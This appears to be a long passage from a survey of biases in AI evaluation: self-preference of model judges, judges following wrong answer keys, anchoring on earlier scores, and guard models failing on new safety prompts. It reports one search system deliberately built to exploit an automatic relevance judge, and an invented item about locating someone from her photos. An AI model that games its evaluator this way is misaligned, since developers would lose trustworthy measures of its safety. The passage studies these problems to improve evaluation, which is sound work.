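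Using o3-mini probably doesn't change that conclusion. It comes from the same developer as two of the seven models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and may repeat some of their mistakes. If so, label bias would inflate the "questions only" figure, and the true gap between labels and questions could be even wider.

The label result is what the shared-error formula predicts when the model that wrote the key also takes the test, since it will tend to repeat its own mistakes. Yuan and colleagues also prove a related result that doesn't mention correct answers at all. Let *p*ᵢ(*y*) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to a question, and suppose there are *T* models. *E*₁ is the average chance that a model's answer matches a label it produced itself. *E*₂ is the average over every pairing of labeller and test-taker, including each model with itself. Then

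*E*₁ − *E*₂ = (1/2*T*²) × the sum of [*p*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*ⱼ(*y*)]² over all *i*, *j* and *y*.

A sum of squares can't be negative, so models on average match their own labels at least as often as they match labels from the whole group. The advantage grows as the models differ more.

Suppose model A marks a borderline prompt unsafe 90% of the time and model B does so 60% of the time. A matches its own label 82% of the time and B matches its own 52% of the time, an average of 67%. They match each other's labels 58% of the time, so the average over all four pairings is 62.5%. But B matches A's labels more often than its own. The theorem applies to the average across models, and a model that answers inconsistently can score lower with its own answer key than with another model's.

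### Correcting and pooling the tests

Yuan's team then tried to remove the bias in four steps:

1. Each generator sees the topics and question types that all the generators proposed, and merges them into one list.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
3. The original generator sees every model's answer and reasoning, and reconsiders its label.
4. The team pools the tests, giving more weight to a test if its scores agree with those of the pool. It recalculates the weights until they settle.

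In mathematics, the steps had these effects. The starting figure differs slightly from the earlier one because the team used a larger comparison group.

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-made benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| One generator, after steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| Several corrected tests, pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| Several corrected tests, pooled with weights | 0.014 | 0.94 |

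The correlation with human-made benchmarks, averaged over three subjects and two ways of generating questions, rose from 0.655 to 0.833. It compares models' scores on the generated and human-made tests, so it shows whether both tests separate strong models from weak ones in the same way, but not whether the scores are right.

Pooling produced most of the reduction in self-bias, even though wrong labels were the main cause of the bias. Reconsidering the labels raised their accuracy only from 87.7% to 89.2%, with o3-mini as the checker. Pooling leaves the wrong labels in place but spreads them over several generators, so no model benefits from all of them. With three generators pooled equally, self-bias was 0.031, about a third of the 0.100 for a single corrected test, which is roughly what simple dilution would produce.

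Pooling is therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one model is safe enough. About a tenth of the pooled labels would still be wrong, and a developer who needs a student's actual failure rate would have to find those errors.

The weights could also make things worse if several generators are related. Agreement with the pool raises a generator's weight, so generators that share mistakes would raise one another's weights. Three of the seven models here were Qwen models or built on one, and two were GPT models. The weighted pool still came closer to the human-made benchmarks than the equally weighted one, so this problem evidently didn't outweigh the benefits in these subjects.

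### Writing the test and scoring it

Mathematics questions have definite answers, but a model has to score translations and chat replies, so a single model can bias a test through both the questions it writes and the scores it gives. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

The task was translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which have relatively little text for models to learn from. The team chose them because all three models translate languages with more text almost perfectly, which makes bias hard to detect. Each model wrote 200 texts per language, and all three translated them.

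In the first condition, a model only wrote the texts, and MetricX-QE, an automatic quality measure unrelated to the three models, scored the translations. In another, the model only scored the translations, and people wrote the texts. In the last, the model did both. The team turned the scores into rankings and measured how much higher a model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests.

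| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | 0.12 places | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Scored translations of human-written texts | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Wrote the texts and scored the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Xu's team concludes that the two biases compound, because doing both jobs produced significantly more bias than writing alone. The comparison with scoring alone gives weaker support, because for Gemini and GPT the combined bias was slightly smaller than the bias from scoring human-written texts. The texts were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, scoring appears to contribute more bias than writing the questions, and only Claude's results suggest that the two biases add up.

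Averaged over the four languages, each model ranked itself first when it did both jobs, so a developer choosing a translation model this way would get a different winner from each judge. Claude gave itself an average rank of 1.12, ahead of Gemini at 1.46 and GPT at 1.51, while both other models ranked Claude last.

The measure uses the other two models' rankings as a stand-in for the truth, because nobody ranked these translations by hand. This somewhat inflates the measured bias, since each of those models also favours itself and ranks its rivals too low. The writing condition is less affected because it was scored with an outside metric.

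### Why a model does better on its own texts

Part of the bias from writing seems to arise because a model avoids material it can't translate when it writes a text together with a reference translation. Gemini's MetricX-QE error score for translating its own Bemba texts fell from 8.5 to 2.7 when it also wrote the reference translations. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in Bemba and Aymara with models that wrote only the texts. Each model still favoured itself, so the bias has at least one other source.

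The remaining bias seems to come from repetitive writing. In the two languages, 22% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating the same phrase, compared with 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's. When translating, Gemini was slightly better than the other models at cleaning up Gemini's broken texts. Between the least varied and most varied quarters of each model's texts, the bias from writing fell from 0.24 places to 0.17 for Gemini, from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT, and from 0.21 to slightly below zero for Claude. When the models also did the scoring, selecting for variety made no significant difference for GPT.

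The bias was much weaker, at no more than 0.15 places, when the models wrote in English and then translated into Bemba or Aymara. The team found a similar pattern with chat prompts, where Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias in English or Korean but clear bias in Bemba. GPT's figure was about 0.2 places in all three languages. But in English, GPT also ranked the other two models higher than the other judges did, so part of its figure probably reflects a tendency to give ties.

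In a further test of family preference, the three models ranked translations by the open models Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3, and all three put Gemma first. Gemini and Gemma both come from Google, yet Gemini gave Gemma an average rank of 1.13, between GPT's 1.11 and Claude's 1.16. A related judge can still get the order right when quality differs this clearly, and Gemma's lead may have been too large for family preference to show.

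### One model's answers as the key

A developer can also take questions from elsewhere and use a model's answers as the key, which isolates the effect of labels. Kim and colleagues did this with general-knowledge questions from HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. They treated the answers of each company's most accurate model as correct and graded the other models against them. This inflated the scores of weaker models, and tended to do so more for models from the same company as the one that supplied the answers.

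This happens because models often choose the same wrong answer. On HELM, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard of 349 open models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Choosing a judge from another company reduces shared errors only modestly. On HELM, being from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture added 8, and accuracy had a smaller effect.

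The most extreme pair on HELM was Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3 from the company Writer. They were both wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim's team knew of no public connection between them. A developer who checked only company names would have considered Palmyra an independent judge of Google's model.

A third dataset is closer to safety labelling because it required subjective judgment. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the team subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings. The differences correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies. But some of that correlation may come from the human ratings. If a person rated a résumé too harshly, every model would seem too generous on it, and the person's error would look like one the models shared.

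### When the evaluator is part of the system

Developers can also build a judge into the system that it later grades. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated this with search engines. Their data came from a 2024 competition in which 75 systems ranked passages for each query. Both people and UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade relevance, judged how relevant the passages were for 27 queries.

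UMBRELA's grades and the human judges' grades initially ranked the 60 best systems similarly, ordering only about 8% of the pairs differently. Clarke and Dietz then re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's grades, as a developer might do to improve a search engine, and scored the re-sorted results with the same grades.

| | Original systems | After re-sorting by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems that UMBRELA and people ordered differently | 8% | 18% |
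| Kendall's tau (1 is the same order, −1 the reverse) | 0.84 | 0.63 |

After the re-sorting, twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels. Judged by UMBRELA alone, these systems would seem to have almost no room left to improve.

The re-sorting improved the systems, since their scores under human labels consistently rose. Using a judge to improve a system can therefore be sensible, but it is a mistake to then evaluate the improved system with the same judge.

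The increase in reversed pairs may overstate the damage. Sorting every system's results by the same grades makes the systems more alike, and small differences between similar systems are hard to measure with 27 queries. UMBRELA and the human judges ordered seven of the ten pairs among the top five systems differently, but some of those reversals could be noise. UMBRELA and people could also have graded on different scales from the start, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.72 may not be due to circularity alone.

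Clarke's group had also entered the real competition with a system built to exploit automatic judging. The system used GPT-4o, with a different prompt from UMBRELA's, to grade passages pooled from 15 searches, then ranked the passages by those grades. It came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human judges. Grading passages similarly to UMBRELA was apparently enough to raise the system's placement, even without access to UMBRELA's own grades.

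### Safeguards from search research

Based on these results, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) advises developers not to grade a system with a judge that they or someone upstream may have built into it, or with a closely related judge. They can reserve one model family for grading and keep it out of every system under test. If several judges vote, they should exclude any judge that shares ancestry with the system. They should also keep comparing the judge's grades with fresh human labels.

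People who see a model's label first tend to accept it, so human checking also needs a safeguard. The paper recommends planting some wrong labels to find out whether the checkers notice. Safety projects in which people review a model's labels could easily add this.

Reserving a model family offers limited protection. Dietz's team acknowledges that different families learn from overlapping text, and text-unicorn and Palmyra made nearly identical mistakes despite coming from different companies. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes a method for generating answer keys for written reports that uses Claude and Llama models for different jobs and ties each item in the key to source documents. Together, these two measures withstood a system designed to exploit circular grading, but the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

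Keeping the answer key secret helps only if models can't guess it. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Insider Knowledge* that systems could reach near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation leaked or were predictable.

### How far the results apply to safety labels

The finding about wrong labels probably carries over best to safety data, because it depends on a model repeating its mistakes and not on the subject. Safety labels also lack a protection that multiple-choice questions have, because two models that are both wrong about a safe-or-unsafe label always agree, while two models that are both wrong on HELM agree 60% of the time. Human checks of GPT-4's verdicts in WildGuard showed that wrong labels are common enough to matter.

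The size of the effect won't carry over directly to guard models. In *SILENCER*, the model that wrote the answer key also took the test, whereas a guard model usually learns from the labeller and copies only some of its errors. A developer could measure the effect for a guard model by grading it against keys from its own labeller, an unrelated model and people.

Even when people write the whole harm policy, part of the answer key can still come from the model that labels the data. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 safety judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from their own.

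Bias from the questions is harder to extend to safety tests. A translator benefits from texts that suit its abilities, but a model that has to refuse a harmful request gains no obvious advantage from having written it in its own style. For *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models from different developers write harmful questions for a Japanese test of medical ethics. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also took the test. Comparing its rank on its own questions with its rank on the other models' questions would show whether writing them gave it an advantage. Safety tests in languages that the generator knows poorly deserve more suspicion, given the results in Bemba and Aymara.

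The search experiment has a close equivalent in safety work. A developer might have a judge pick the safest of several replies, train a student model on its picks, and then report the student's failure rate as measured by the same judge. The student may actually become safer, as the search systems became better, but the judge's score would probably exaggerate the improvement. The figures of 0.95 and 0.72 measure the order of search results, so they can't be used to predict the size of that exaggeration.

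*RADAR* (2025), a framework for safety evaluation, states that a judge misses more harmful replies when they come from models in its own family. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) provides a more concrete check. It trained a reasoning model to be safer and measured the result with Llama Guard, then used a judge based on DeepSeek to regrade the trained model's 400 replies to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

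| | DeepSeek judge: unsafe | DeepSeek judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
| Llama Guard: safe | 13 | 325 |

The judges agreed on 90% of the replies, mostly because both labeled the large majority safe. Of the 62 replies that Llama Guard labeled unsafe, the DeepSeek judge labeled 26 safe. The DeepSeek judge labeled only 49 replies unsafe overall, so Llama Guard doesn't look lenient here.

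Replacing the judge had a larger effect on the apparent improvement. Llama Guard had marked 252 replies as unsafe before training and safe afterwards. The DeepSeek judge also rated 246 of the new replies safe, but in 100 of those cases it rated the original reply safe too, which left 146 confirmed changes from unsafe to safe. No person settled these disagreements, so either judge could be right about the original replies.

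## Experiments on how judges use an answer key

A developer can ask a judge to grade a reply unaided, or give it an answer key and ask whether the reply matches. The key is meant to keep the judge from relying on its own assessment. Whether this works depends on how often the key is wrong and what the judge does when the key contradicts the verdict it would have given without it. Most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments on factual questions and image captions, but one experiment used human-labelled messages from a compliance system, which is close to safety labelling.

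### One safety item, graded three ways

In an invented item, a user says that her sister has moved and won't share the new address, and asks how to work it out from photos the sister posts online. The chatbot explains how to use the street signs and shop names in the background. The developer's policy counts this answer as unsafe because it helps someone find a person who doesn't want to be found. A careless labeller might mark it safe because the photos are public and the user is family.

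Suppose one judge would make that same mistake and another would not.

| Key shown to the judge | Judge that would call the reply safe | Judge that would call it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong | Right |
| "Unsafe" (correct) | Right if it follows the key | Right |
| "Safe" (wrong) | Wrong | Wrong if it follows the key |

The correct key can help a judge only if the judge would have made the mistake without it, and the wrong key can't mislead a judge that would have made the mistake anyway.

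Over a whole test, let *e*ⱼ be the share of items the judge gets wrong without a key, *e*ₖ the share the key gets wrong, and *f* the chance that the judge follows a key that contradicts its own verdict. The key repairs some of the judge's errors and introduces some of its own. Errors that both make stay wrong either way, so they cancel out, which leaves

change in the judge's accuracy = *f* × (*e*ⱼ − *e*ₖ).

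This assumes that every label is either safe or unsafe and that *f* is the same whether the key is right or wrong. A key then helps only if it is more accurate than the unaided judge. The more closely a judge follows the key, the more a good key raises its accuracy and a bad key lowers it.

The formula doesn't depend on relatedness, but relatedness affects how many of the key's errors anyone can find. When the judge grades without the key, its verdicts contradict the key's errors only where the judge doesn't make the same errors.

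### Swapped keys

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges follow a deliberately wrong answer key. They took about 1,000 questions from each of three public question sets (NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ) and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. Each question had its original key and a swapped one. GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence answer matching each key, and thirteen GPT, Llama and Qwen judges graded both answers against both keys.

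The judges' task was to mark each answer against the key supplied. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means following the key, even a false one. The main measure is

accuracy gap = accuracy with original keys − accuracy with swapped keys.

A judge with a gap of zero applies false keys as reliably as true ones.

Random swaps replaced the key with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, the key for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. On the science questions in SciQ, these swaps cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The last two columns of the table show which answers the judges accepted when given the swapped key.

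| Judge | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, swapped key | False answers accepted (they match the key) | True answers accepted (they contradict the key) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |

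GPT-4o scored 49.8% because it rejected almost every answer, not because it was guessing. It rejected the true answers as well as the false ones that matched the key. The small Qwen3 model accepted most answers of both kinds. With a bad key, GPT-4o would therefore give every student a low score, and the Qwen3 model would give every student a high one.

Random swaps are a poor model of labelling mistakes, since few labellers would name an actor when the right answer is Shere Khan. The team also had GPT-5 write believable wrong keys, such as one saying that Iceland is made up of glaciers rather than volcanoes. With these keys, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was 22.0 points, down from 48.7 with random swaps. Eleven of the thirteen judges accepted more than 80% of the false answers that matched a believable wrong key. Mistakes in safety labels are usually believable, so it would be wrong to treat GPT-4o's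 resistance to wrong keys as typical protection.

GPT-5 is the best of these judges by the paper's measure. That ranking would hold for a developer with a reliable answer key, but GPT-5 would also pass on nearly all of the errors in an unreliable one.

Larger judges did not consistently have smaller gaps. Reasoning before the verdict greatly helped some models. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap was 49.3 points for Qwen3-30B and 13.8 for its reasoning version. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its gap on random swaps from 48.7 to 66.2 points but lowered its gap on believable swaps from 22.0 to 17.8. The researchers read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all 50 the judge had used its own knowledge instead of the key. Telling the judge to use only the key reduced the random-swap gap, but only to 34.1 points.

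### When the wrong key matches the judge's own answer

The most important condition tested whether conflict with the judge's own knowledge caused these failures. Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions without a key. When a judge's answer differed from the original key, they used that answer as the swapped key. The accuracy gap nearly vanished on NQ-Open. The judges could evidently apply a swapped key when it matched their own answers, so a general inability to follow instructions doesn't explain the earlier failures.

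Two other results support the same conclusion. Gaps were larger when the swapped key named a famous person than an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. In the cases with larger gaps, the key probably contradicted something the judge had learned more firmly.

In the own-answer condition, however, the original key contradicted the judge, and judges followed it about as well as the key containing their own answer. If every contradiction disrupted them, they should have been less accurate with the original key. The judge had missed the expected answer on these questions, so its knowledge may have been shaky enough for it to accept either key. Some differences between the keys were also slight, such as "secularism" in place of "separationism".

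When a judge grades safety data against a wrong answer key, it is probably least likely to contradict the key if a related model wrote it, though the experiment did not test this directly. Judges went along with wrong keys that matched their own answers, and a related model's mistakes should match those answers more often than an unrelated model's. The strength of this inference depends on how similar the models' mistakes are, and Kim and colleagues found that similarity to be modest on average between models from one company. The key's source also matters less for a judge like GPT-5, which followed almost any key. With a judge like GPT-4o, an unrelated model's mistakes would at least produce some contradictions for a person to investigate.

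### Keys that leave out correct answers

A key can also be accurate but incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied short factual answers from a public dataset called EVOUNA. They found 26 answers that human annotators judged factually correct but were marked incorrect in the dataset because they didn't match its reference list. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.291 and 0.339 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave them averages between 0.645 and 0.780.

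The key had already failed on those 26 answers, so they show how badly a judge can do with an incomplete key but not how often this happens. To estimate the frequency, the team drew a larger sample of 998 new answers and had people label 400 of them. By its weighted estimate, about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in the dataset were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. A mismatch with the key was therefore much weaker evidence that an answer was wrong than a match was that it was correct.

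The team built a grader, FactForm, around this asymmetry. It normally accepts an answer that matches a reference. Otherwise it checks the answer against a short note, which a language model writes from Wikipedia passages after seeing only the question, so the answer can't influence the evidence. If the note isn't enough to decide, the judge may use its own knowledge.

| Grader | Average error on correct answers | Average error on incorrect answers |
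|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge with references only | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 |

FactForm gave credit to many correct answers that would otherwise have been marked wrong, but it also gave more credit to wrong answers. That could be a bad tradeoff for a safety test, where passing a harmful reply is usually worse than failing a harmless one. The reference-only judge was also more accurate on the answers that the dataset marked correct. These results used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm's error was no lower than the other graders' when averaged over correct and incorrect answers.

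Answers missing from the key can also change which system a developer chooses. In a pilot with 141 answers, Feng and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence with adjusted versions of it, using the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An exact-match key rejected 42% of the correct answers. The adjusted versions looked 0.239 points better than the original when scored with this key, but were 0.103 points worse when scored with human labels. On new questions scored with human labels, the original was still better, but by only 0.017 points, and the uncertainty range included zero.

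Safety rubrics could have the same gap. If a rubric lists only an outright refusal as acceptable, a judge might fail a reply that declines and then tells the user where to find help. Retrieval is harder to apply to safety grading, because a judge can't use Wikipedia to decide whether a reply breaks a developer's policy. The judge might instead consult the policy's full text and a record of past rulings, but these experiments didn't test that.

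### The judge's own answer as the key

When no key exists, a judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this with eleven judges, which graded answers from three generally weaker models on 21 tasks. Without a reference, the judges were too generous. On the academic test MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points above the true share.

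Using their own answers as a key helped judges when those answers were right. On MMLU-Pro questions that the judge had answered correctly and the other model had not, the judges' F1 scores rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. When the judge's own answer was wrong, its grading got worse. The method beat ordinary step-by-step judging on MMLU-Pro when the judge could answer more than half the questions correctly. The team expects this threshold to vary between datasets.

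A judge can grade more accurately when it uses its own answer as the key, because its answers could be more accurate than its unaided verdicts, which leaned toward "correct". Safe-or-unsafe labels leave less room for this improvement, because the judge's answer to "is this reply safe?" is already its verdict. The method might help more if the judge first writes an example of a good reply or a rubric.

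When the judge writes its own reference answer, its grades also depend more on what it knows. After adjustment for whether the graded answer was right, the correlation between answering an MMLU-Pro question correctly and judging it correctly rose from 0.13–0.29 to 0.41–0.59. A student that repeats the judge's mistake will match the reference and pass, which is the wrong-label bias that Yuan and colleagues found in model-written tests. Some judges in Lin and colleagues' experiment were related to some of the answering models, but the paper doesn't compare related pairs with unrelated ones.

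### Earlier scores and labels

Pipelines often grade an item more than once, and an old grade left in the prompt can act as an unofficial answer key. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight judges and 20 fixed texts. Judges scored each text from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. This score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

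Seven of the eight judges gave detectably lower scores when they saw this information. The table shows the changes for five judges. Cohen's *d* is the change divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Judge | Change in score | Cohen's *d* | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
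| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

The pass rates of the last two judges didn't change detectably. A meaningless number and its note led Claude and GPT-4.1 to fail many texts that they would otherwise have passed.

"Anchoring" usually means that an estimate moves toward a number someone has just seen. Here the size of the number sometimes made little difference. On one story, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the drop was almost the same whether the previous score was given as 1.0 or 3.9. Being told that the text had failed before may have been enough to lower the score. The prompt introduced the attempt number and the previous score together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also used only failing scores, so it doesn't show whether a high previous score would raise the next one.

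The compliance experiment is closer to safety work. People had labelled 441 messages from marketing campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and a Llama 3 classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it didn't see the classifier's label and 11.3% when it did. For the 219 messages the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers supplied a false "previous" label. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these correctly on its own, but it switched to the false label on 17 of them (10.2%).

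When shown no old label, GPT-4.1 mislabelled 174 of the 222 messages that the classifier had mislabelled. It chose the same wrong label as the classifier for 146 of them, although each message had two possible wrong labels and the two models come from different developers. Over all 441 messages, GPT-4.1 matched the human labels 215 times and the classifier's labels 219 times. The models may have misread the policy in the same way, or the human labels may have depended on something that the prompts didn't convey. In either case, GPT-4.1's agreement with the classifier was poor evidence that a label was right.

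Kapetanovic and colleagues tried warning the judge to ignore earlier scores and asking it to reason step by step, but neither remedy worked on numerical scores. On one summarisation text, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning, and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. The warning worked better on the compliance labels. With it, accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the false label, and only 7 of 163 correct verdicts changed to that label. But even with the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected only 22.5% of the classifier's real errors when it saw the old label, against 29.7% when it didn't. Leaving old grades out of the prompt is simpler and avoids the problem. Human reviewers who see a model's label face a similar risk.

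### Whether a key reduces self-preference

The best argument for giving a judge an answer key is that it leaves less room for favouritism. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B answer 300 questions, then grade their own and each other's answers against reference answers. They found no significant self-preference and attributed this to the references. But they didn't report the same grading without references, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the references made the difference.

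The paper contains a good example of judges applying an answer key too literally. One question asked for Neil Armstrong's exact words on the Moon, and the answer given was "one small step for man". Human annotators accepted it, but the judges rejected it because the reference had "a man". The paper counts this rejection in the judges' favour.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) used image captions to make the missing comparison. Twelve models each described 4,500 images, and every model scored all the captions both with and without human-written references. The team adjusted for each judge's strictness and each model's caption quality. The resulting score measures how many standard deviations a judge's rating of its own captions is above the average rating from all twelve judges.

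| Judge | Self-preference without references | Self-preference with references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 1.09 | 2.16 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.86 | 2.62 |

References lowered self-preference in the first four models and raised it in the other four. Self-preference stayed above zero for all twelve judges, both with and without references.

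The increases may be partly an effect of the scale, because the scores measure how much a judge stands out from the others rather than how many points it adds to its own grade. Suppose a judge rates its own captions 0.10 above average when the spread between judges is 0.05, which gives a score of 2. If references reduce the excess to 0.05 and the spread to 0.02, the score rises to 2.5 even though the favouritism has halved.

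An answer key that completely removed self-preference could still contain wrong answers. A judge that follows such a key will score a student that repeats the key's mistakes above an equally accurate student that doesn't, even if the judge has no preference for either student. Replacing the judge with one from an unrelated developer would not change that score advantage if the new judge followed the same key.

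## Tests of a shared harm taxonomy with new prompts and changed policies

When one harm taxonomy defines the training data, the test items and the grading rules, a good score can hide three kinds of failure. A harm may be missing from the taxonomy, so nobody writes or grades examples of it. A category may have different limits under another developer's policy, so some verdicts that are right under one policy are wrong under the other. Or the student model may have learned the usual wording of prompts written from the taxonomy, and so miss the same harm when it is worded differently.

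Most of the evidence comes from audits and comparisons on safety data. One controlled experiment changed the definition of safety that judges received. None of the studies varied how closely the models were related.

Sharing a taxonomy is common. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard model whose developers adopted the taxonomy of S-Eval, a safety benchmark, partly to avoid the biases of writing their own. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), 13 of the 14 published training categories correspond to a category in one of the test sets. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) introduces a new taxonomy developed from a list that merges an earlier benchmark's categories, the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, and the categories of the first two Llama Guard models.

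### Ten guard models on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

The drop barely shows in the overall figure because only a tenth of the prompts were new. It is also hard to compare between models because the two sets had different proportions of harmless and harmful prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard model that called everything safe would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, so its score would drop by about 32 points even though it had memorised nothing.

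The published figures allow a rough correction. Young doesn't report how each model did on the ten harmless new prompts, so the last column gives the range of possible results, calculated by assuming the model got all ten wrong and then all ten right. A negative number means the model did better on the new harmful prompts.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Published drop (points) | Drop on harmful prompts alone (points) |
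|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains after the correction, as do the drops for the next two models. Llama Guard's drop nearly disappears because it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Young recommends judging guard models by how little their performance falls on new prompts, but Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B ranks first by that measure with an accuracy of about 50% on the new set.

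Young suggests that developers may have trained on the public prompts, but says the study can't prove it. The new prompts were also less explicit about their harm. Five categories containing 105 of the 145 new prompts had error rates between 77% and 97% across the models, and seem to account for about nine-tenths of the errors on the new set. The models apparently did much better on the other 40 prompts, which were just as new. Difficulty therefore explains the errors better than novelty alone, though training on the public prompts could still have raised the scores on them.

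Some of the errors may reflect differences in policy. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89, but a few of the new prompts resemble questions that an honest employee might ask. A guard model could call such a prompt safe under its own taxonomy and be marked wrong. The new set is also small, so scores on it have a margin of error of up to 8.2 points, and Young, who wrote it, expected it to be difficult. A researcher could isolate the effect of wording by rewriting the public prompts without changing the harm or how explicit it is, then testing the models on both versions.

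### Labels that can be predicted without seeing the harm

A test can also contain clues that have nothing to do with harm. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, November 2026) audited six benchmarks of situational safety, where the same request can be safe or unsafe depending on the scene. For example, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, and the picture shows the view either from above a rail yard or from the track.

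In the chat part of the MSSBench benchmark, a rule that classified every image with a side longer than 640 pixels as unsafe was right 82.3% of the time. Of the seven commercial models tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. The rule worked because the benchmark's developers had taken the safe images from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones from the web.

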